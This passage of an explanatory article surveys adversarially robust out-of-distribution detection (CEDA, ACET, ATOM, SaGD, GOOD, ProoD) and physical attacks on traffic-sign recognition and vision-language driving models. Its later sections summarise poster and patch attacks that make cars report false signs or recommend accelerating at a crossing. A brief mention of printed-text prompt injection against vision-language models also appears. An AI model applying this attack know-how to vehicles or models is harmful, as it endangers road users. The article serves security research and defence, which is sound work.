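A post-hoc detector has to work with whatever the classifier has learned, and ordinary training gives a classifier no reason to be unsure about a beach ball. Engineers can change this by adding outliers to the training data and penalising the network for being confident about them. Training then minimises

(average loss on familiar images) + λ × (average penalty on outliers),

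where λ sets how much the outliers count. The outliers need no labels, so they are cheap to collect. The difficulty is deciding which ones to use.

### Penalising confidence on noise and on photographs

Hein and colleagues proposed a method of this kind called CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation). Its penalty is the logarithm of the network's confidence, ln(largest p_k). The network's confidence on the beach ball is 0.9988, so the penalty is about −0.001. The penalty is lowest, at about −1.10, when all three classes have a probability of one third.

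CEDA's outliers are random noise. Half are training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half are images made of random values. Hein and colleagues blurred both kinds and stretched the contrast back to the full range. They chose noise because they did not want to assume what real outliers would look like.

Outlier exposure, which another group developed at about the same time, uses real images from other sources. Its penalty is the average of −ln(p_k) over all the classes, which is 5.00 for the beach ball and at least 1.10 for any input. This penalty corrects extreme overconfidence more strongly than CEDA's does. At a confidence of 0.9988, its slope with respect to the "stop" logit is 0.67, compared with 0.001 for CEDA's. But Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) describe the difference between the two penalties as typically minor in practice in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust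 Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*.

Both methods lower the confidence only at the outliers themselves. ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), also from Hein and colleagues, lowers it in a region around each one. For a noise image z, it searches for the most confident image u within a budget ε and penalises the network for that one:

(1/N) × Σ_i loss(x_i, y_i) + λ × E_z [ max over u with ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ ε of ln(largest p_k(u)) ].

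The first term is the average loss on the N familiar images, and E_z is the average over noise images. The condition on u keeps each pixel value within ε of its value in z. Hein and colleagues set ε to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77/255, and searched for u with 40 steps of PGD. This search only approximates the maximum, so a better one might find a u for which the network's confidence is higher.

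### Confident images next to unconfident ones

Hein and colleagues presented the first results in 2019. The table shows average confidence, which cannot fall below 0.1 because each network has ten classes. They produced the attacked noise by taking new noise images of the same kind and running 200 steps of PGD to raise the confidence, again with a budget of 0.3.

| Training data | Images shown | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
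|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Noise | 0.463 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Handwritten digits | Attacked noise | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| Handwritten digits | Pictures of clothing | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.239 |
| House numbers | Noise | 0.720 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | Attacked noise | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.551 | 0.435 |
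| House numbers | Classrooms | 0.722 | 0.364 | 0.148 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacked noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

On unaltered noise, the CIFAR-10 network trained with CEDA had an average confidence of 0.100, the lowest possible, but the attack found nearby images with an average confidence of 0.985. The attacked noise nearly always received higher confidence than real CIFAR-10 photographs, and the AUROC was 3.2%. Low average confidence on randomly chosen outliers therefore gives little protection against an attacker who searches around them. The digit network was an exception, since CEDA alone was enough there.

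A network can be unsure about one image and confident about a nearly identical one because the effects of thousands of tiny pixel changes add up, as in the earlier PGD example. Training on the noise image alone makes the gap between the logits small for that image but does not stop the gap from growing for images close to it.

ACET does, and on these three datasets its error rate on familiar images stayed within half a percentage point of the ordinary network's. It also reduced confidence on ordinary adversarial examples, which were not used in training. For CIFAR-10, average confidence on these examples fell from 1.000 to 0.633, which was still too high to distinguish them reliably from familiar images.

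But the test used the same kind of noise and the same budget as the training. On real photographs, the CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET was no less confident than the ordinary one; both averaged 0.764 on CIFAR-100. Brighter noise could also make a network overconfident, as the ReLU theorem would suggest. When Hein and colleagues repeated their test with noise that was scaled up and capped, the house-number network trained with ACET was still more than 95% confident on half of the images, while the equivalent CIFAR-10 network was that confident on only 3.4%.

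### Photographs under attack

Training on noise may teach a network too little about photographs, so outlier exposure trains it to be unsure about photographs instead. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, used 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small pictures from the web. Outlier exposure reduced the FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 network from 51% to 4% on six sets of unaltered outliers that the network had not trained on. But an attack with a budget of 8/255 raised the FPR95 to 99.94%, so outlier exposure has the same weakness as CEDA.

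ATOM (adversarial training with informative outlier mining) gives the classifier an extra class for outliers, as Sehwag and colleagues did with their background class. During training, it attacks half of the outliers with five steps of PGD that lower the probability of the extra class, and trains the network to put them in that class anyway. It also selects which outliers to train on, which Chen and colleagues call mining.

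Selection helps because most outliers soon become too easy. Chen and colleagues found that a network trained on randomly chosen outliers quickly puts nearly all of them in the extra class with a probability close to 1, after which it learns little from them. The task is like drawing a circle around the familiar data. A distant outlier lies outside both a well-placed circle and a badly placed one, so only outliers just beyond the edge help distinguish the two.

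Before each pass through the training data, ATOM therefore scores 400,000 random outliers and ranks them from hardest to easiest. For CIFAR-10, it skips the hardest 50,000 and trains on the next 100,000. It skips the hardest images because the collection still contains pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, and training on a picture of a truck as an outlier would teach the network to reject trucks.

The table gives the FPR95 of networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the corruption test, Chen and colleagues applied 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, to each outlier at five levels. They then submitted whichever of the 75 versions the detector scored as most familiar. The last column combines this test with the pixel attack. Unlike Hein and colleagues, Chen and colleagues trained ACET on photographs.

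| Method | Unaltered | Worst corruption | Attacked at 8/255 | Corrupted, then attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, softmax confidence | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Outlier exposure | 4% | 56% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Background class (Sehwag and colleagues) | 25% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| ACET | 12% | 67% | 74% | 97% |
| ATOM without attacked outliers | 2% | 31% | 99.9% | 100% |
| ATOM without selection | 3% | 42% | 44% | 65% |
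| ATOM | 2% | 25% | 21% | 39% |

Training on attacked outliers made the largest difference, cutting the FPR95 under attack from 99.9% to 21%. Part of this improvement came from selecting the outliers, since random ones left the FPR95 at 44%. The background class did much worse in Chen and colleagues' tests than in Sehwag and colleagues' own, where targeted attacks from ImageNet pictures succeeded only 7% of the time after training on such pictures. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues' attack only had to move an image out of the background class and into any other class.

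These tests are stronger than many because Chen and colleagues wrote a separate attack for each kind of detector. The attack on ATOM directly lowers the probability of the extra class, which is the score ATOM uses. It ran for 40 steps from a random start, so a longer attack or one with many restarts could be more effective. Chen and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. ATOM did worse on CIFAR-100, where its FPR95 was 32% on unaltered outliers and 39% on attacked ones.

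Stoica and colleagues name ALOE as another detector that trains on attacked images. They object that such training takes a lot of computation, and Chen and colleagues' running times support this. On one graphics processor, ordinary training took 2.5 hours, outlier exposure took 5 and ATOM took 21.

### Recent results and the attacks behind them

ATOM does not address attacks on familiar images. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues proposed ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), which trains on attacked versions of both familiar and unfamiliar images. It is meant to resist refusal attacks as well as acceptance attacks.

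*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes SaGD, a method that needs no outliers for training. It alters the familiar images with adversarial attacks and trains the network to place them correctly in two curved feature spaces. One of these is the surface of a sphere, where images of the same class gather around a centre and the centres of different classes stay apart. The detector measures the distance from a new image to the nearest training images.

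The "sharpness" in the name refers to how quickly the training loss rises when the network's weights change slightly. Attacked images tend to make the loss vary unevenly as the weights change, so training converges poorly. At each step, SaGD first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most and calculates the gradient there. It then uses this gradient to update the original weights. Over many steps, this favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

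The next table shows the FPR95 averaged over six sets of outliers. The averages cover unaltered images and five kinds of attack, including PGD. The attacks changed both familiar images and outliers by at most 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 24% | 66% | 56% | 73% | 79% | 77% |
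| ATD | 27% | 57% | 43% | 63% | 74% | 68% |
| SaGD | 22% | 29% | 28% | 51% | 48% | 50% |

SaGD had the lowest error rates of the three, and most of the gain came from training on attacked images. Its average error rate on CIFAR-10 was 73% without those images, compared with 32% without the sharpness step. The choice of training attack was just as important. SaGD trains on an attack called Jitter, which rescales the logits and adds noise to the attacker's goal. Replacing Jitter with any of four other attacks raised the average error rate to between 59% and 86%.

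The figures under attack are probably too favourable, because none of the attacks described for SaGD targets its nearest-neighbour score. The tests that the paper calls "adaptive" use Auto-PGD, which adapts its own step size, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, but neither adapts to the defence. On CIFAR-100, PGD improved SaGD's FPR95 from 51% to 48%, which suggests that it was changing the images in ways that hardly affected the detector. Attacking a detector's own score can make a large difference. ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 55% under PGD in the SaGD tests but 0.2% when Chen and colleagues attacked its score at the same budget, although the networks and the number of steps also differed.

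For the same reason, SaGD's AUROC of 95% on CIFAR-10 under PGD does not show that it is stronger than ROSS, which reached at most 59% at the same budget. The attack on ROSS followed the gradient of its base score, and nobody appears to have run an equivalent attack on SaGD.

### Proving an upper bound

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) broke two published defences with better adapted attacks. An attacker's search is especially unreliable around outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that every unit in some layer of a network may be switched off there, which leaves the attacker with a gradient of zero. They used 500 steps, five restarts and examples transferred from other networks, but still warned that they might have overestimated the robustness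 of some methods.

A certified defence replaces the search with a proof. For an outlier x and a radius ε, it calculates an upper bound on the confidence that holds everywhere within that radius, whatever the attack. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained such bounds for noise images and proved that their classifier becomes unsure far from the training data. In one test, they proved that the confidence around a noise image stays below 1.1 times its minimum possible value, while attacks made other methods confident there. However, according to Bitterwolf and colleagues, the method gives no meaningful guarantee around images that resemble the training data.

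Bitterwolf and colleagues extended the bounds to photographs with a method called GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection). It uses interval bound propagation, which tracks a range for each value in the network instead of a single number. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.5 and 0.2, and ε is 0.1. The first can be from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. A unit that computes 2 × first − 3 × second + 0.1 outputs at most 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0 and at least 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0. The method computes the next layer's ranges from these, and so on up to the logits.

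At the end, the method has an upper limit on how far any logit can lead any other. With three classes and a limit of 0.5 on every lead, the confidence cannot exceed

1 / (1 + 2 × exp(−0.5)) = 0.45.

GOOD trains the network to keep these limits low around outliers.

The ranges always contain the true value but are often wider than necessary. If a later unit subtracted the value above from a copy of itself, the result would always be 0, but the ranges would allow anything from −1 to 1. This excess width builds up from layer to layer and can make the bound useless in a deep network.

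The table shows Bitterwolf and colleagues' results for two of their training sets. The radius is 0.03 (about 8/255) for house numbers and 0.01 (between 2/255 and 3/255) for CIFAR-10. The outliers are CIFAR-10 images for the house-number networks and CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 networks. GOOD-80 applies the bound only to the 80% of training outliers that are easiest to keep unconfident, because some of the web pictures belong to CIFAR-10 classes.

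| Training data | Method | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Ordinary training | 95.5% | 95.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| House numbers | Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 100.0% | 62.5% | 0% |
| House numbers | ACET | 96.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| House numbers | GOOD-100 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
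| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | GOOD-100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns, since the attack may have missed a more damaging input and the proven bound may be too low. For GOOD-100 on house numbers, it lies between 98.1% and 98.4%, a range of only 0.3 percentage points for that radius and those outliers. For ACET on CIFAR-10, it could be anywhere from 0% to 74.5%. ACET may well be more robust than GOOD on CIFAR-10, but nobody has proved it.

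On CIFAR-10, the best guarantee is barely better than guessing. Training for it also makes ordinary outliers harder to detect, lowering the AUROC from 84.3% with normal training to 70.0%. The guarantee can be stronger for single images. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, GOOD-80 guarantees a confidence below 22.7% for every class within a radius of 0.01. A model trained with outlier exposure was unsure about the original photograph, but an attack made it overconfident.

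Bitterwolf and colleagues emphasise that GOOD loses almost no accuracy, contrasting its 90.1% on CIFAR-10 with the 71.2% of a network certified against attacks on familiar images at 2/255. In their 2021 paper, the same three researchers called GOOD's accuracy far from the state of the art. Both judgements hold because GOOD matches an ordinary network of the same design, but that design has to be shallow for the bounds to work. Deeper networks are far more accurate on CIFAR-10, and the method does not scale to ImageNet.

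### A certified filter beside an ordinary classifier

Meinke and colleagues get around this problem by certifying only a small part of the system. Their method, ProoD, uses one network to estimate the probability q that an input is familiar and another to classify it. If the classifier gives class k a probability of c_k, the final probability is

p_k = q × c_k + (1 − q)/K.

When q is low, every class gets a probability near 1/K, whatever the classifier outputs. Even if an attacker pushes c_k to 1, the confidence cannot exceed 1/K + q × (K − 1)/K. The network that computes q must be shallow enough for interval bounds, but the classifier can have any design.

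In the beach ball example with three classes, suppose the bounds prove that q stays below 0.1 for every altered version of the ball within the radius. The confidence then cannot exceed 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.40, so a system with a threshold of 0.995 will hand over control. But the formula also lowers the confidence for the real stop sign. If q is 0.9 and the classifier's confidence is 0.980, the final confidence is only 0.915.

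Meinke and colleagues note that q tends to be low because training treats familiar images and outliers as equally common. They correct for this by adding an offset to the logit behind q. An offset of 2 raises the sign's confidence from 0.915 to 0.970, but it also raises the limit for the ball from 0.40 to 0.63. An engineer can therefore trade part of the guarantee for better performance on ordinary inputs. Meinke and colleagues report that a suitable offset causes almost no loss in accuracy or in the detection of unaltered outliers. They also constrain the filter's weights so that the combined system does not become certain far from the training data.

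Neither GOOD nor ProoD covers altered familiar images, so an attacker can still try to trigger handovers. Each bound also holds only for one starting image and one radius, so it does not cover larger changes, or a rotation that moves many pixels a long way. Azizmalayeri and colleagues wrote in 2022 that certified defences could not compete with adversarially trained ones at the common budget of 8/255.

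### Outliers that nobody trained on

All the methods that train on outliers require the designer to choose them in advance, and an attacker can choose others later. Researchers therefore test on collections they did not train on, with mixed results. For house numbers, GOOD's guarantees extended beyond the web pictures used in training to three other sets of photographs, with a guaranteed AUROC of at least 97% on each. For handwritten digits, GOOD-100 was not trained on letters, yet its average confidence on them was 27%, against 92% for an ordinary network. But under an attack with a radius of 0.3, its AUROC on letters fell from 99% to 54%, and the guaranteed value was 3%.

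ATOM's resistance also carried over to corruptions, none of which it had trained on. An ATOM network trained on house numbers accepted 5% of corrupted outliers and 7% of attacked ones, but 96% of outliers that were first corrupted and then attacked. The version trained on CIFAR-100 accepted 93% of corrupted outliers even without a pixel attack.

The choice of training outliers can matter as much as the choice of method. When Chen and colleagues replaced the web pictures with random crops from ImageNet, ATOM's FPR95 on unaltered outliers fell from 32% to 15% for the CIFAR-100 network. In the SaGD paper, a version of ATOM trained on Food-101, a collection of food photographs, accepted 24% of unaltered outliers and 66% of attacked ones on CIFAR-10, higher than the 2% and 21% that Chen and colleagues had measured. The two studies also used somewhat different test sets and attacks, so the food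 pictures may not account for the whole gap.

SaGD's designer does not have to choose outliers but still has to choose an attack to train on. A network trained on PGD instead of Jitter accepted only 20% of images altered by FGSM, a related attack, but wrongly accepted 87% of unaltered outliers.

Hu and Pang's search for generated faces comes closest to what a determined attacker would do. With white-box access, they got more than half of the faces past a version of ATOM trained on ImageNet pictures. A designer could add generated faces to the training set, but the attacker could then switch to generating something else.

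## False traffic signs and other attacks on driving systems

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker passed a digital picture straight to a network. On the road, an attacker can only place an object where a camera will see it. The driving system then processes the camera's picture in several steps before the car brakes or changes speed, and a false label must persist through every step to affect how the car drives.

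### From the camera to the brake

*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) used a sign-recognition pipeline with separate detection and classification steps. A shape detector first searches a video frame for circles. The program cuts out each circle, shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels and passes it to a classifier trained on 43 kinds of traffic sign. If the confidence of the top label is below a threshold, the program drops the circle as a false alarm. Newer systems usually combine detection and classification in an object detector, a network that draws boxes around the objects in a frame and gives each box a label and a confidence.

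A camera detects a sign before the car reaches it, so many systems store the label until the car gets there. In many cars on sale, the system then only shows a symbol on the dashboard, and the driver does the braking. More automated systems can brake or change speed themselves.

Researchers distinguish two aims of these attacks. An appearing attack makes the system report a sign that is not there. The attacker puts up an outlier, such as a poster, and needs the system to mislabel it with high confidence, as with the beach ball. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, which is a familiar input, by keeping its confidence in the right label below the threshold.

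### Altered logos and blank signs

Sitawarin and colleagues first tested their classifier on unaltered objects. It labelled company logos with low confidence on average, and the labels changed with the camera angle and lighting. It labelled blank coloured discs with high confidence, but those labels changed just as much. A confidence threshold would therefore stop most of the logos but not the discs. The researchers suggest also ignoring any object whose label keeps changing from one frame to the next. Real signs passed both checks, with stable labels and confidence close to 1.

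To get an altered logo or disc past both checks, the attack had to produce one chosen label, with high confidence, at many distances and angles. In digital tests, 85.7% of 140 altered logos received the chosen label. The rate fell to 65.1% when a program varied the angle, brightness and size of each picture. On pictures of real traffic signs, the same attack succeeded 54.3% of the time without these variations and 36.7% with them. The higher rates for logos fit the earlier point that an outlier has no correct label for the attack to overcome.

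For the road test, Sitawarin and colleagues printed two signs of each kind and fixed them to a pole. They drove towards each one at about 16 km/h, starting 25 metres away, with a camera behind the windscreen. Among the frames with a detection, they measured the share to which the classifier gave the chosen label. They then ran the same videos through a second classifier that they had not used in the attack.

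| Printed sign | Success on the classifier under attack | Success on the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Altered blank sign | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Altered logo | 52.5% | 32.7% |
| Altered traffic sign | 92.8% | 96.7% |

Sitawarin and colleagues summarise these results as success rates of over 90%, which is true for the blank signs and the traffic signs but not for the logos. They suspect that one of the logos had a difficult target label.

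The figures also cover only signs the researchers picked for doing well in simulation, and the second column covers only the best sign of each kind. In digital tests on the second classifier, 14.3% of the altered logos and 3.3% of the altered blank signs worked. An attacker who can't test signs on the target system would therefore succeed far less often than the table shows. A strict confidence threshold of 0.995 would also have rejected at least some of the successful frames, because their average confidence was between 0.92 and 0.96.

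The same team also built signs that show one picture from a driver's height and another from the camera's. In an indoor test, the classifier correctly labeled the picture visible from each angle with a confidence of 1.0. An OOD detector would have no basis for rejecting such a sign, because the camera captures a familiar traffic sign.

The researchers did this work in 2018 on a pipeline they assembled themselves. They left the car's other sensors out of the study, and no vehicle braked in response to a sign.

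### Production cars and hidden signs

Manufacturers do not publish their recognition software, so an attacker has to prepare a sign on a substitute network and hope it also works on the car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024; presented at the NDSS computer security conference in 2025) tested how often this succeeds. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from major brands and tried three attacks from earlier papers meant to hide signs from the software, each prepared on two substitute networks. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both, which made five pairs of car and sign type and, with three attacks and two networks for each pair, 30 combinations.

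The researchers drove past each sign three times and checked whether the car displayed it. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two, both involving the stop sign and the same car, hid the sign in all three runs. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 6 of 90 runs (6.67%), while the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on networks not used to create the attacks.

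Those earlier rates were a poor guide to the results on cars. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, had reportedly fooled a commercial car of an unnamed model, but it failed on all four cars tested. The attack with the lowest rate, 18.9%, was one of the two that worked every time. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had released the code. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better on the networks the attacks were designed for, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the failures.

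With only three runs, an attack that worked 20% of the time would still fail every time in about half of such tests. Wang and colleagues reply that each approach gives the car many chances to detect the sign, and that they saw no variation between runs. They also drove at only 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. Their claim that the results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is too generous, because it counts all the sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

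### When one detection is enough

Wang and colleagues noticed that the cars' displays did not always match what the camera saw at that moment. A new speed limit appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign, and in one car the stop symbol stayed on until the car had passed. To find out how long the systems stored a sign, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past where the sign had been.

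Three of the four cars still behaved in every run as if the sign were there, even after a minute. Ordinary tracking, which links detections of the same object across frames, keeps a lost object for at most about three seconds. Wang and colleagues call the longer storage spatial memorization because the system clears the sign when the car passes the sign's position, rather than after a set time.

This design affects the two kinds of attack in opposite ways. A hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the system could detect and store the sign, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. Suppose the sign comes into range at a distance d, the car travels at speed v, and the system needs t seconds to detect and store a sign. The approach then contains

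m = d / (v × t)

such moments. If the attack succeeds at moment i with probability f_i, and the moments are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

hiding: f_1 × f_2 × … × f_m

appearing: 1 − (1 − f_1) × (1 − f_2) × … × (1 − f_m).

The table compares an appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment with a hiding attack that works 90% of the time.

| Number of moments | Appearing attack, 10% per moment | Hiding attack, 90% per moment |
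|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 81% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 12.2% |

With 20 moments, the weak attack succeeds about seven times as often as the strong one. Wang and colleagues use two to five moments in their own calculations because one second of viewing was enough for the cars to store a sign, but the true storage time may be shorter. At 30 miles per hour and a range of 30 metres, a storage time of one second gives about two moments, while a ninth of a second gives 20.

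Treating the 20 moments as independent is a simplification. Two frames a ninth of a second apart show almost the same picture, so an attack that fails in one will usually fail in the next. If all 20 moments always had the same outcome, the success rates would stay at 10% and 90%. On a real approach, the rates probably fall between these and the ones that assume independence.

An attack can hide a sign from an object detector in most frames and still rarely hide it throughout an approach. Wang and colleagues tested ordinary detectors on printed signs filmed outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres, using attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector. One hiding attack succeeded in 56.8% of frames on average, but the rate was 100% at the longest distances and only 10% between 5 and 10 metres. If one moment is counted in each five-metre band, the chance of hiding the sign throughout would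 be 0.65%. Averaged over several speeds and storage times, that chance was 6.6%.

The same correction can reverse the ranking of two attacks. An earlier paper proposed a hiding attack and an appearing attack, and the hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames. With memory included, the hiding attack reached 45.1% and the appearing attack 87.6%. On detectors the attacker had not used, the figures were 12.4% and 64.2%. Wang and colleagues calculated all of these figures from the formulas rather than measuring them on a car.

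They suggest that spatial memorization is a major reason why so few hiding attacks worked on the production cars. Their results support this explanation only weakly. The one car without the memory resisted all six stop sign attacks, and the only car that any attack fooled had it. In that car, the two successful attacks must have hidden the sign at every moment that mattered. The failures may therefore have more to do with differences between the substitute networks and the cars' own software.

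### False signs shown to production cars

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on their four cars, so their road tests give no direct evidence about appearing attacks. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues later tested appearing attacks on two production cars. Their posters came from an image generator and resembled logos or street art. They were meant to make the cars report a speed limit of 5 km/h or a warning about children crossing.

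The researchers drove past the posters ten times in each scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side. They cleared the car's memory between runs, and a passenger watched the displays, where the false sign appeared in 97% of runs overall. That is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks, as expected from spatial memorization. However, the two studies used different cars, signs and attack methods. Two researchers worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

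Ma and colleagues used a driving simulator to test whether their false stop sign would make a car brake, since a symbol on the car's display does not show that. The vehicle stopped in all ten runs with their sign, but never with three earlier appearing attacks. At least one of those earlier attacks worked only at close range, which left the vehicle too little time to respond. A single detection can therefore put a false sign on the dashboard, but it has to come early enough to change how the car drives. Ma and colleagues warn that sudden braking on a fast road could cause a rear-end collision, though they did not test this.

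They also asked 121 people about the pictures. For the new posters, 21% of answers said the picture showed a real sign of the target type, compared with 90% for genuine signs. People and detectors evidently rely on different features. When the researchers removed the word from pictures based on a stop sign, only 19% of people still recognised a stop sign, but the detector did so 82% of the time because it relied more on shape and colour. The posters were still fairly conspicuous, since only 41% of answers said such a picture was likely to appear in daily life.

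### What maps, lidar and tracking can catch

A car could use a map of traffic signs to detect false ones, such as a stop sign in the middle of a motorway or a limit of 5 km/h on a main road. But road crews put up genuine temporary signs that no map contains, and a system that accepted only mapped signs would miss those. The four cars that Wang and colleagues tested evidently did not require a map match, because they displayed real signs during tests on the roof of a car park, where no map would list any. The researchers also read the websites and manuals of 13 brands whose cars recognise signs by camera. They found no mention of maps or other sources for 12 brands, though a manual may not describe everything the software does.

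Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so it can detect an object's position and shape, but not normally the picture printed on it. It wouldn't help against a poster on a roadside pole, which has the right shape and position for a sign. It should be more useful against a picture on a pedestrian's shirt or the back of a lorry, both of which Ma and colleagues mention as possible places for an attack, because real traffic signs don't move. Sitawarin and colleagues likewise expected other sensors to expose some false signs, but left the question to future work.

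Tracking can filter out labels that appear only intermittently. Suppose the system stores a sign only after detecting it at three consecutive moments. In the example with 20 independent moments, this reduces the success of the weak appearing attack from 87.8% to 1.6%. But the same rule makes real signs easier to hide. The hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds in 98.4% of approaches instead of 12.2%, because it can fail a few times and still succeed, as long as it never fails at three consecutive moments.

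The rule also works only against attacks that succeed intermittently. It would reject unaltered logos and blank discs, because their labels change with the viewing angle. But the altered blank signs in the 2018 road test received the attacker's chosen label in 96.5% of frames. At that rate, three frames in a row would all receive that label about 90% of the time, even if the frames were independent.

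Some defences remove regions of the image that look like an attack. Ma and colleagues tried three of these against their posters. The strongest lowered the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs. The defence that interfered least with detecting real signs allowed the detector to find 97% of them, but 83% of the attacks still succeeded.

### Driving models without a fixed list of labels

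A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in ordinary sentences. It can identify a beach ball correctly because it does not have to choose from 43 traffic signs. Researchers have begun to build driving systems around such models, which describe the scene and recommend an action, such as braking for a pedestrian.

This removes the forced choice between known labels, but the system must still turn whatever the model writes into one of a few actions, such as braking, accelerating or steering. The model also begins with a vision encoder, a network that compresses the picture into features. Pictures of unrelated things can have nearly the same features, as with the vase, train and cake that passed for a zebra.

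Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked three of these driving models in a simulator. In one scene, a car approached a crossing with a pedestrian on it, and an altered advertisement on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, a billboard beside a motorway was meant to make it recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier. The attackers could see the models' answers but not their internals. The table gives the share of frames across both scenes in which the model made the unsafe recommendation, and the share in which it mentioned the pedestrian.

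| Model | Unsafe action, no attack | Unsafe action, attack | Pedestrian mentioned, no attack | Pedestrian mentioned, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

A correct description did not guarantee a safe action. At the crossing, LeapVAD recommended accelerating in 68.4% of frames and mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2%, so it did both in at least 16.6%. However, the researchers counted mentions by searching for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing", so the 48.2% may include frames where LeapVAD mentioned only the crossing.

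The errors also persisted across frames. The longest run of unsafe recommendations averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames, or more than three seconds, because the researchers sampled a frame every half second. A rule that waited for three matching frames would not have stopped these errors. The study measured recommended actions but not confidence, so it does not show whether a reject option would have handed over control.

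A driver's choice of model may offer little protection. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, used the same three models and simulator to test whether an advertisement made for one model also works on the others. At the crossing, it kept 73% to 91% of its success rate. When the models' predictions were combined, the attack still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time. The researchers attribute 77% to 82% of the models' weakness to the vision encoder, which suggests that a freer choice of words does little to fix the problem. The same core team ran both studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The second study's comparison runs also had no altered picture, whereas an ordinary advertisement in the same place would have shown how much of the effect came from the attack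 itself.

In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) digitally altered recorded driving videos and checked whether the models' descriptions of them changed. On two collections of videos, the attack succeeded 46% and 47% of the time against Dolphins, a model built for driving, and between 71% and 96.5% against two general models. These rates are not comparable with those from the simulator, because the models were not controlling a real or simulated vehicle. The researchers also measured success by how few words the old and new descriptions had in common, so a harmless rewording could count as a success.

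Because these models can read, they may also follow instructions written on objects in the scene, a weakness that sign classifiers lack. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* that printed text misled general models in up to 98% of simulated trials and in over 80% of trials on a small unmanned ground vehicle with a camera, though they did not test a road car.

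## Crashes in which vehicles misjudged what was in front of them

Accidental misjudgements by driving systems have injured and killed people, whereas attacks have so far produced false symbols on dashboards and unsafe recommendations in simulators. Investigators have reconstructed two such accidental crashes in detail, in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023. The federal investigations of 2025 and 2026 discussed below also concern accidental errors.

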